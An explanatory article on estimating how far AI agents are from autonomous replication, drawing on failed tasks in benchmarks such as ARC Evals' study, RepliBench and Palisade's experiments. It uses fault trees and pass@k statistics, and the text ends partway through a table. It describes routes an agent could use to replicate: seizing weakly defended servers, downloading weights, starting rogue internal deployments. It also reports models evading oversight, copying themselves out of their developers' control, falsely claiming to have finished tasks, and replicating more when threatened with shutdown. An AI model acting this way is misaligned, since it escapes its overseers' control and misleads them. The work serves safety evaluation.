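# Estimating the safety margin from failed tasks in autonomous replication benchmarks

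## Replication benchmarks and the meaning of a safety margin

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI agent to set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. An agent here means a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as running a command, reading the output, opening a website and trying again. Since 2023, several research groups have built tests that split replication into smaller tasks, such as renting a server or installing a model on it, and recorded which ones agents can do. The safety margin is the distance between what a model can do now and the threshold, a stated level of replication capability at which the danger would begin. Much of the evidence for the size of that margin comes from the tasks agents fail.

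Copies need computers to run on, which somebody has to pay for or break into. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, therefore used a broader notion, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system capable of ARA can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and notice when a strategy fails and switch to another. The definition deliberately doesn't require the system to be able to steal its own weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) from its developer. Somebody else might leak or steal them, and Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk in that case.

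An operator can switch off a faulty program on a server he controls, but no one person can switch off every copy once copies run on machines belonging to many strangers. Kinniment and colleagues write that assessing the risk then means asking what the system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which might earn money to pay for more copies or train better successors. *RepliBench*, a benchmark of replication abilities from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that the harm could range from that of a bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and that it may be especially hard to reverse. Copies spread across several countries would be harder still to shut down. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a 2026 experiment by the research group Palisade in which an agent left copies on weakly defended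 test machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

Some security specialists doubt that such a spread would get far. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly objects that a large model would have to push about 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every hop, which defenders would almost certainly notice. This objection is mainly about whether replication could start, and much less about whether anyone could undo it. It is also weaker for small models. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (small by the standards of 2026) could already do many of the individual steps on household devices, though they could not reliably complete the full sequence.

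### Testing the parts instead of the whole

The most direct test would be to release an agent on the internet with orders to spread, but if it succeeded, the test would cause the accident it was meant to help prevent. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) instead propose proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a system that cannot do them also cannot carry out the dangerous plan. A component task is a proxy that tests one ability replication seems to require.

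In an end-to-end test, the agent must complete every step unaided. Researchers can run one inside a closed network, but the result then depends on which defences, payment services and identity checks they build into it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 empirical studies and found none with high external validity, meaning good grounds for thinking that a study's results carry over to real deployment. They suggest that responsible research practice may limit how realistic tests of the most dangerous properties can be. Their two studies on autonomous replication conflicted, and they rated the evidence "speculative". Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

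Component tasks also give a graded result. An agent that cannot replicate scores zero on an end-to-end test and may well do so again a year later, even if the number of component tasks it passes has risen from three to seven. But the results support an inference in only one direction. The AI Security Institute argues that models that cannot perform all of RepliBench's tasks probably cannot replicate, given its account of what replication requires, but it does not claim that a model that passes them all could replicate.

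A developer who cites failed tasks as grounds for releasing a model is making an inability argument: the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even if it tries. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* observes that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. According to Clymer and colleagues, the argument assumes that a red team (testers who play the attacker) has listed the strategies that could lead to the harm about as well as real attackers or the system itself could. It also assumes that the red team has designed proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. Finally, it assumes that the system fails these tasks even after further training on them, that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, and that the system will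 keep failing for as long as it is in use.

These premises are all easier to defend when the system is far from the threshold. The AI Security Institute says in its template that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because evaluators become less sure that the tests measure the real capability and that the threshold is in the right place. Knowing only that a system failed is therefore a weak basis for an inability argument. Evaluators also need to estimate how far it fell short, and they need that estimate while the argument still applies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy) will rely mainly on inability, and that other arguments will replace it if capabilities keep growing and systems cross the thresholds.

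### The ARC Evals study of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, a testing organisation that has since become METR, made an early attempt to measure this distance. They built four example agents from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one version of Anthropic's Claude. Scaffolding, the software that carries out the actions a model chooses and reports back the results, let all four agents run commands. It let three of them also browse the web and hand parts of a job to fresh copies of the model. Each agent attempted 12 tasks once each, and a human graded all 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete.

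The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to jobs that the team considered nearly as hard as ARA, such as retraining an open model to handle longer texts. Staff checked actions that would affect the outside world and simulated the results of some. For example, in a phishing exercise against a student who had agreed to take part, they planned to intercept every message and answer it themselves. For most tasks, they also gave the agents the accounts they needed, because agents often failed to open accounts and requiring this in all 12 tasks would have tested the same weakness each time.

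Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, and they covered only four tasks. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read stories on the BBC's website. No agent produced a Bitcoin wallet it could use, got an open model running on a rented server, or wrote a working agent of its own. The agents often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but then got stuck in loops, invented results, or misread an error message. One agent, asked to make sure its own software would always restart, issued a command that would have shut the software down if the real program had been running on that machine.

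Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that were easier than ARA. They were fairly confident that any agent capable of ARA in messy real conditions could do most or all of the 12, so they concluded that agents that failed eight or more were far from ARA. This is an inability argument, and it looks sound for the agents they tested. One run per task is too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 5 per cent, but the agents failed too many tasks, of too many kinds, for that to change the conclusion.

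They were much less confident about what would come next, and warned that the results did not rule out ARA in near-future agents. The results gave little assurance about a next generation of models, such as one with 100 times the effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computation), unless developers also tested such a model partway through its training. Better scaffolding or further training of existing models might also close the gap, and the study contains slight evidence of this. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version with nearly the same scaffolding, although nobody had trained it for replication. The team also knew of no evidence that scores on tests like theirs improve smoothly as models grow, so a low score did not guarantee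 that models would approach ARA slowly. Palisade's copying agents appeared less than three years after the study.

### Margins in probability, effort and time

Clymer and colleagues describe the margin of safety as the gap in difficulty between the hardest task a system can do and the dangerous act itself. Difficulty has no agreed unit, but a figure meant to guide decisions needs one. Three units are in practical use, and the ARC Evals findings already relate to all of them.

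A margin in probability is the gap between how often an agent completes the whole task chain (the ordered steps that must all succeed for one route to replication) and the success rate that the threshold allows. The many failed runs of 2023 are evidence about this margin. A margin in effort is how much elicitation (the prompts, tools and extra training used to draw ability out of a model) would have to improve to close the gap. Kinniment and colleagues were judging effort when they called it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could come close to ARA. A margin in time is how long it will take models to cross the threshold, which is the subject of their warning about 100 times the effective compute.

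An example with invented numbers shows how far the three can diverge. Take a chain of ten steps with one component task for each, and set the threshold at one complete success in ten unaided attempts. A model completes eight of the tasks 95 per cent of the time and fails the other two, getting through each in only 5 per cent of attempts. If the steps succeed or fail independently and the agent gets one try at each, the chance of completing the chain is

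0.95⁸ × 0.05² ≈ 0.0017,

or about once in 600 attempts. The threshold is sixty times higher, which looks comfortable.

Suppose both failures come from a clumsy browsing tool, and one engineer could build a better one in two weeks and raise both rates to 80 per cent. The chain would then succeed 42 per cent of the time, far above the threshold, so the margin in effort is at most two weeks of one person's work. Suppose instead that nobody builds the tool, and the developer releases a new model every six months. The next model succeeds at each task 20 per cent of the time, and its successor 45 per cent. The chain's success rate rises to just under 3 per cent and then to 13 per cent. Only the second model crosses the threshold, so the margin in time is a year.

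The right figure to base a decision on depends mostly on who can access the model. If anyone can download the weights, two weeks of work is hardly an obstacle and the one-year figure is irrelevant. If the developer keeps the weights secure and controls the tools, the one-year figure is a better guide to when stronger safeguards must be ready. The once-in-600 figure describes only the agent the testers built, with one try at each step.

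RepliBench contains a real example of this divergence. Every model that the AI Security Institute tested completely failed a simulated identity check, so the margin in probability looked as wide as possible for any route that required such a check. The institute nevertheless expected later models to score substantially better on that task, because image generation had advanced since it ran the tests. The margin in time was therefore short, but a reader could not have inferred this from the scores alone.

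### Capability and propensity

All three margins concern capability, which is whether an agent can replicate when told to. They don't measure propensity, which is whether it would try to replicate in actual use. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, holds that loss of control requires both capability and propensity, and it classes ARA as a capability. A model that could replicate but would never do so on its own poses no danger of this kind unless someone orders it to replicate. Kinniment and colleagues also considered this possibility, since people might deliberately deploy such systems to do harm.

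Evaluators have reasons to settle capability first. An inability argument, if it holds, holds whatever the model is inclined to do. Propensity is also harder to establish, because it varies with circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent in an open environment may encounter an unlimited range of other agents, so findings about its behaviour become outdated. It concludes that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more evaluation has to rely on capability. The AI Security Institute goes further, suggesting that models in the wild may be held back more by a lack of ability than by a lack of motive. It bases this on recent experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of their developers' control, though these took place in artificial settings and the institute words its conclusion cautiously. If it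 is right, safety depends mostly on the capability margin.

In practice, inability and unwillingness are hard to tell apart, because an unwilling model can look like an incapable one. The GPT-4 and Claude agents of 2023 often refused parts of their tasks. Staff at ARC Evals overrode the refusals because they wanted to measure ability, not willingness. In one run of the phishing exercise they did so ten times, for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. The AI Security Institute later saw less obvious forms of avoidance. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, some noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused, and some skipped the parts that seemed ethically dubious. If an evaluator scores such a run as a failure, they may record an inability that does not exist, which would make the calculated safety margin too wide.

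## Defining the threshold and drawing the task chain

The size of a safety margin depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold. Researchers have set very different thresholds, and an agent that has passed the lowest can still be far from the highest.

### One copy, sustained spread, or a population that resists shutdown

The lowest threshold in use is a single working copy. In some experiments, the copy didn't have to leave the agent's machine, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work on AI and blockchains, reports that existing models can do this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a higher threshold, requiring the agent to deploy a complete replica, with its weights, its program code and the software needed to run them, onto other machines without human supervision.

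*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Palisade experiment, counts a run as a success once the copy on the new machine answers requests. It also uses a stricter criterion, under which the new copy must start its own agent against the next target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download, met the first criterion in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse (19 per cent). In a variant that also required it to launch the next agent, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6 per cent). The samples are small and part of the gap may be due to chance, but adding a condition cannot raise the success rate.

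The researchers had prepared every machine that these copies landed on. Each had the processors needed to run the model, one easy flaw, no defences and an address that the agent already knew. Sustained spread, the next threshold up, requires the agent to replicate without this preparation. Its copies must keep finding new machines, or money to rent them, so that each copy makes on average at least one more before somebody removes it. Palisade's chain covered three new machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes and ended only because the researchers stopped it. This is good evidence that a copy can repeat the process, but the researchers supplied the easy targets. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable processors and that an agent can reach and exploit, but they did not test this.

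The highest threshold is a population of copies that people cannot get rid of. In 2024, METR introduced this as a separate class of threat called rogue replication. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defines it as an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to keep anyone from shutting those resources down. An agent doing this would have to avoid fraud-prevention teams and the police, and METR expects it would need to be far more reliable than current agents, at much more complex operations. METR also notes that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on programming benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. For these reasons, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely for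 any model OpenAI might develop over the following six months, provided progress stayed on trend.

News reports of AI systems "escaping" usually describe something short of this. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of a test environment, full escape, and infiltrating an organisation from inside. Sourbut writes that the first two have already happened, while the last two remain hypothetical. His running example is the 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Breaking in and breaking out are steps towards rogue replication, but an agent can do both without any copy of it outlasting the incident.

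"Cannot be shut down" is also hard to test unless the definition specifies who is trying to shut the agents down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* defines "unstoppable autonomous agents" as agents that cannot be shut down, but a population that defeats one hosting company's abuse team might not last a week against several governments working together. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) offers a better model, although it concerns agents running inside AI companies. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents there could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents working without any human's knowledge or approval, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority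 effort to shut it down. Testers can simulate these conditions because they specify the opponent and how hard it tries. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Some writers instead define the threshold by task length. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR for an estimate that autonomous replication requires agents that can do weeks-long tasks, and notes that GPT-5 completed software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, judging even a projected upper bound of 20 hours too low for rogue replication. Task length is convenient because researchers already measure it, but it is a proxy for abilities that improve at different rates. By June 2026, METR was reporting that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify.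 The same agents were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and modelling adversaries, which a population of agents under attack would depend on. A threshold of several weeks' work would have looked close or already crossed if measured on those software projects rather than on these weaker abilities.

Evaluators can no longer use a threshold set by the large developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities) at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer holds up a release.

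Of the three heights, sustained spread seems the most useful for a margin that is meant to guide decisions. Several models have already put a working copy on a prepared machine, so there is no margin left to measure there, and nobody can safely test whether a population would survive a worldwide effort to remove it. A usable statement of the threshold also has to fix the starting point, the opposition, the help allowed and the success rate. For example:

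*An agent that starts with its own weights on one rented server, and with no money or other accounts, keeps at least ten working copies running for 30 days on machines it has obtained itself, against the ordinary defences of hosting companies and without human help, in at least one attempt in ten.*

The numbers in the threshold are invented. Readers may well dispute them, but can see what they are disputing. The threshold's wording also determines which steps the agent has to complete. For example, this agent already has its weights, so stealing them is not one of the steps.

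### RepliBench's fault tree

Engineers use fault tree analysis to work out how a complex system could fail. They write the failure at the top and list the events that would cause it, then repeat this for each event until they reach ones simple enough to study. For RepliBench, the AI Security Institute used a modified version of this method with autonomous replication at the top. The institute placed four capabilities it considers necessary beneath it, and divided those into 20 task families containing 86 tasks (the institute's page gives 65 in one place).

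The first capability is obtaining weights, which means the agent extracts its own weights from a controlled environment. In one task family, it must move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. The second capability is replicating onto compute, which means the agent deploys itself on new systems. The institute tests, among other things, whether an agent can set up copies across a network of machines and whether a copy can do the same.

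The third capability, obtaining resources, means acquiring the money or computing power that new copies need. Its tasks include the identity check that every model failed and signing up for a cloud account with simulated email and text-message verification. The fourth, persistence, means keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control for extended periods. In one family of persistence tasks, the agent must follow a fixed specification to build software that coordinates a network of machines.

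Because the tree includes persistence, an agent that made one copy and lost it an hour later would not meet the threshold. The tree also includes an earlier step, weight theft, which the ARC Evals study left out of its definition. Failure to extract protected weights is reassuring only for models whose weights are secret. If anyone can download the model, the evaluator should delete that branch before counting failures.

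*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists adaptation as a component of autonomous replication, but the four capabilities do not include it. An agent needs some ability to adapt to finish any long task, but tasks that testers set up in advance can only partly measure how it would cope with an obstacle nobody foresaw.

One experiment in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) divides the steps differently, partly because it tests whether agents would replicate unprompted. An automated process keeps scaling down a set of services, one of which is the agent. One milestone requires the agent to recognise the threat and form the intent to counteract it, and the third milestone is replication. A milestone for intent would weaken an inability argument, because an agent that stops there may still be able to replicate. In another experiment, when the researchers told OpenAI's o4-mini that failing its task would lead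 to its shutdown, its replication score rose from 20 to 30 per cent. A threat doesn't teach a model how to copy itself, and the paper describes the change as a partial recovery of willingness.

### AND branches and OR branches

In a fault tree, an AND branch requires every event beneath it to happen, while an OR branch requires only one. RepliBench's four capabilities join at an AND branch, since the institute holds that an agent needs all of them. Acquiring resources, lower in the tree, is an OR branch. The institute asks whether the agent can acquire money *or* compute, and an agent that gets computers directly doesn't need money to rent them.

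A task chain is one complete route through the tree. To draw it, the evaluator follows every line at an AND branch and picks a single line at each OR branch, so a tree with several OR branches contains many chains. Write each route as the set of steps it needs, R₁ to Rₙ, and let F be the set of steps that the agent fails. The failures block replication only if

F ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every route i,

which means that every route contains at least one failed step. A single failed step can therefore block replication by itself only if every route needs it.

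An agent that already has its weights could get a computer by renting one or by taking one over. To rent one, it must earn money, open an account, pass an identity check, install a copy of itself and keep the copy running. To take one over, it must find a suitable server, gain control of it, install the copy and keep the copy running. The two routes share their last two steps, so there are seven different steps in all.

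| Steps the agent fails | Renting a server | Taking over a server | Can it replicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Blocked | Open | Yes |
| Earning money, opening an account, identity check | Blocked | Open | Yes |
| Identity check, finding a suitable server | Blocked | Blocked | No |
| Installing the copy | Blocked | Blocked | No |

A count of failed tasks, or an average score across a benchmark, is a poor measure of distance from the threshold. The agent in the second row fails three of seven steps and still has a route to replication, while the agent in the last row fails only one and has none. In the third row, two failures together block the agent, and repairing either one would reopen a route. The margin in effort is therefore the effort required for the easier repair.

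The AI Security Institute is careful about what it infers from its identity check. It concludes from the models' failure that they would face significant barriers to traditional financial systems without human helpers. This claim covers one branch and leaves open whether an agent could replicate by another. Palisade's agents used another route, taking over servers that already had the right processors, so they needed no money, account or proof of identity. This route has obstacles too. Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of servers on the open internet have suitable processors, and that real servers have firewalls and intrusion detection, which their targets lacked. But the failed identity check is not evidence about whether an agent can find suitable servers or break into them, so an evaluator who wants to know the margin on this route has to test both.

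Evaluators can also mistake an OR branch for an AND branch by assuming that an agent will proceed as they would. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in a fixed order, including logging in to the target. On one target, 107 of 114 runs gained full control of the machine but only 90 logged in, so at least 17 skipped this seemingly required step. The flaw in that target made the login unnecessary. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the model's weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. An evaluator who had tested only the transfer between machines would have missed this route.

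### The asymmetric claim and its condition

The AI Security Institute claims that failing the tasks suggests an agent cannot replicate, but passing them does not prove that it can. Suppose an agent must be able to do every one of the tasks T₁ to Tₙ in order to replicate. Then an agent that cannot do one of them cannot replicate. An agent that can do them all might still be unable to replicate, because the tasks may not be sufficient.

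An agent might also pass every task and still not replicate, for practical reasons. In a component task, testers put the agent in the right starting position, often with simulated services that behave predictably. In a real attempt, the agent has to reach each starting position on its own and carry what it has learned from one step to the next. Air and colleagues saw this with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which worked as two agents, one to break in and one to copy the model. The first agent gained full control of the target in 30 runs, but the second found the model's files in only 12 of them. Most of the other 18 runs failed at the handover, before the second agent started, and separate tests of the two skills would not include that step.

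Failing a task shows that an agent cannot replicate autonomously only if the task is necessary for replication, a condition the AI Security Institute includes with the words "under the model we are considering". Even with that condition, the claim is too strong if taken literally, because RepliBench contains easier and harder variants of the same tasks, and an agent that cannot get weights past the strongest protection may still get them past a weak one. The claim is reasonable if it refers to the difficulty an agent would really face at the threshold.

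A decomposition can leave out a necessary step or a whole route. If it leaves out a necessary step, such as adapting to a new defence, passing all the tasks is weaker evidence of ability than it seemed, but failing one is still evidence of inability. If it leaves out a workable route, failing a task no longer shows that the agent is unable to replicate, because the agent may not need the step it failed. At least four kinds of route are easy to overlook.

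The first involves people. Autonomous replication excludes human help by definition, but an agent that has help can still cause the damage. Air and colleagues distinguish agents that replicate on their own initiative from agents that somebody deploys on purpose. In the second case, a person can rent the first servers in their own name, so the agent never faces an identity check. If the weights are public, refusals offer little protection on this route. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that there is no robust way yet to build safeguards into such a model. Evaluators should therefore report one margin with a human helper and one without.

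An agent can also install a different model. Palisade's testers reached Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's servers, so it had no access to its own weights, and they gave it Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead. It got a working Qwen system running in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81 per cent. Strictly, this isn't replication, because the new system is not a copy of Claude, but it means a population of agents could spread without the theft of Claude's weights. Qwen then has to make the next copy, and on the same target it managed this in only 19 per cent of runs. A strong model can thus start a population of agents that are much worse at spreading than it is. This becomes less reassuring as small models improve, and the newer and smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33 per cent on a single processor.

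A third possibility is that no machine holds a whole copy. In Anthropic's research on household devices, the model ran in pieces across several of them. Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer for this. He expects a real system like this to put only a small coordinating program on each machine it compromises. If a test requires an agent to install a complete copy of itself on one new machine, the agent would fail on a device too small for the model, even if ten such devices could run it together. There is still little evidence that this approach works in practice, and Bailey notes that Anthropic used an emulated network and a trivial flaw.

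Finally, the agent might never leave its developer. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment" as separate pathways. An agent on the second pathway runs on the company's own computers, which already have the weights and processors it needs. It doesn't need to extract weights, earn money or pass an identity check, so most of RepliBench's tree is irrelevant to it. Whether this counts as replication depends on the threshold. The example threshold given earlier probably excludes this case, because it requires machines that the agent has obtained itself. An evaluator using that threshold would need a separate argument to cover the danger.

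Evaluators can check part of a decomposition by giving the component tasks to an agent that has already replicated in a closed test. If the agent fails a task, that task was not necessary, at least for the route it took and the threshold it reached. Palisade's agents would suit this check, and the identity task is an obvious candidate for removal if the threshold is a single copy. The check works only for routes that some agent has already completed. For other routes, evaluators depend on people who are good at finding workarounds, and should ask them about each failed step before counting it towards the margin.

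## Scoring component tasks and reading their failures

After laying out the task chain, an evaluator estimates a success rate for each step by counting passes and failures on component tasks. The raw count can mislead because there may be too few attempts to support the rate, and some failures may have nothing to do with ability.

### RepliBench's results in 2025

The AI Security Institute ran RepliBench on seven frontier models in 2025 and concluded that they could not yet perform every component of replication. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. These are pass@10 scores, which measure how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

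Models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, pick suitably sized servers and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They were weak at passing the identity check, setting up robust, lasting deployments from scratch, and getting model weights past the more realistic protections.

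Scores rose clearly from older to newer models, and newer models have since replaced those tested in 2025. In the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models came to complete apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. By 2026, Palisade's agents could also deploy copies on easy targets. The 2025 figures are therefore poor evidence about present models, but they illustrate well how to read such scores.

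### From pass@10 to a rate per attempt

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a pass@10 of 50 per cent solves a task half the time when it has ten tries. Its success rate on a single attempt is p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067, or about one in fifteen.

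The figure "15 of 20" means that the model scored 50 per cent or less on the other five families, not that it was unable to do them. A task with a pass@10 of 40 per cent falls below that line, but by the same formula the model still completes it in about 5 per cent of single attempts. Complete failure, as on the identity check, is much stronger evidence of inability.

When a family's score is an average over several tasks, its pass@10 does not determine its pass@1. Suppose that a family has two tasks and that the model always solves one and never solves the other. Its average pass@10 and average pass@1 are both 50 per cent. If the model instead solves each task in 6.7 per cent of attempts, the average pass@10 is still 50 per cent, but the average pass@1 is only 6.7 per cent. A family average of 50 per cent at pass@10 is therefore consistent with any average single-attempt rate from 6.7 to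 50 per cent, so an evaluator who wants a safety margin needs the results for each task.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard way to estimate pass@k from data. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 50 per cent. The estimate of pass@10 is 100 per cent, because there is only one group of ten and it contains the success. A tester who makes exactly ten attempts can therefore only get a pass@10 of 0 or 100 per cent on any one task, and a single lucky run decides which.

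Evaluators also cannot safely extend the curve to more attempts than they made. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of attempts per task does not generally determine pass@k for much larger k.

An agent that fails ten attempts at a task might have a true success rate of zero, or it might have a rate of 1 per cent, which would still produce ten straight failures 90 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Concentrating attempts on the hardest tasks does not remove this uncertainty in general, according to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. The uncertainty matters for replication because a population of copies could make far more attempts than any tester.

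The right measure for a step depends on what happens to the agent after a failed attempt. Pass@1 fits steps where one failure prevents another try, for example because it alerts a defender or gets an account closed. Pass@k fits steps that the agent can easily repeat, such as installing software on a machine it already controls, provided it can tell when it has succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu also discuss pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which equals pᵏ. It suits steps that an agent has to get right every time, such as restoring a copy after each restart. An agent that succeeds at this 90 per cent of the time gets through ten restarts in a row only 35 per cent of the time.

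Pass@1 can also rise without a similar rise in pass@k at higher k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on office tasks in five business settings. The training raised average pass@1 by between 4 and 15 percentage points, depending on the setting. At five attempts the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at twenty it had almost disappeared. They conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Training may similarly improve a replication step with a low pass@1 and a high pass@10, so that step deserves less trust as a barrier than its pass@1 suggests. This made pass@10 a cautious choice for RepliBench, though Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

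### What zero successes prove

An agent that fails every attempt has an observed success rate of zero, but its true rate may be well above that. To find out how far above, an evaluator can look for the rate at which an unbroken run of failures would be surprising. With n attempts and the usual 5 per cent standard for surprise, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

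If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, the upper limit on its true success rate is 25.9 per cent. An agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row only one time in twenty, so the evaluator can exclude higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. If it fails all 100 attempts, the limit is about 3 per cent. For 30 or more attempts, the limit is approximately 3 divided by n, where n is the number of attempts.

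Ten failures are thus weak evidence of inability. They are compatible with a true success rate of 25.9 per cent, which would give the agent a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in its next ten attempts. A pass@10 estimate of zero from ten attempts at one task therefore cannot exclude a true pass@10 of 95 per cent. With one attempt per task, as in the ARC Evals study, a failure cannot exclude a true success rate of 95 per cent on that task, taken alone.

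The usual error bars don't help when every attempt fails. Evaluators often estimate a rate's uncertainty by putting the observed rate into a formula for its standard error, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that the result in this case is exactly zero. A chart drawn this way shows a zero-height bar with no visible error, which can make the least certain inability look like the most certain.

An evaluator can also choose a success rate to exclude and calculate how many attempts that requires. Excluding a success rate above 10 per cent takes 29 attempts without a success, and excluding one above 1 per cent takes 299. RepliBench has 86 tasks, and because they are long, several hundred attempts at each would be expensive. It makes more sense to concentrate the attempts on the few steps that block every route to replication.

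### One task and the wider population of tasks

All of these limits concern a single task. Repeating one simulated identity check a hundred times doesn't show whether an agent could get past hosting companies' identity checks in general, which is the kind of broader question an evaluator usually wants to answer.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that a benchmark has M tasks, drawn independently from some larger population, and that the agent attempts each of them N times. The variance of its average success rate, as an estimate for the whole population, is

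τ²/M + q/(NM).

Here τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate varies across tasks, and q is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the true rate on one task. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48 per cent and the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct one. Unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would have reduced the correct standard error only to about 7.1 points.

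For an agent that never succeeds, the effect is easier to see in the upper limits. Suppose that it makes 100 attempts at identity checks and fails them all:

| How the tester spreads the 100 attempts | Upper limit for each check tested | Upper limit for the average over all such checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts at one check | 3% | 95% |
| 10 attempts at each of 10 checks | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 1 attempt at each of 100 checks | 95% | 3% |

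The last column assumes that the tester picks the checks at random. It gives the limit for the least favourable case, in which the agent always gets past some checks and never gets past others. If all checks were equally hard, the limit would be 3 per cent in every row.

The relevant column depends on what the task represents. Evaluators need to run a task many times if it reproduces the exact obstacle, such as a company's protections around its own weights, but they need many different examples if the task represents a large class of obstacles. Even then, the average across those examples may understate the risk, because an agent that can choose where to open an account only has to pass the weakest check it can find.

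Real benchmarks rarely meet the assumption that tasks are chosen at random. RepliBench, for example, derives its tasks from a fault tree. Milletarì and Kundu caution that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. An error bar on "15 of 20 families" would therefore mean little.

### Sorting failures from transcripts

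Not every recorded failure shows a lack of ability, although all have been counted that way so far. Some failures come from unwillingness, and the institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* attributes others to trouble with tools, which need not reflect a limit on ability. Telling these cases apart requires reading the transcript, which records the agent's instructions, comments, actions and their results.

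Six kinds of failure cover most of what evaluators have found:

| Kind of failure | What the reviewer finds | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | Missing software, lost connections, or a grader that rejects correct work | Repair the task and repeat every attempt the fault touched |
| Refusal | The agent declines the task, openly or by drifting to something else | Repeat with different instructions or a version of the model that refuses less |
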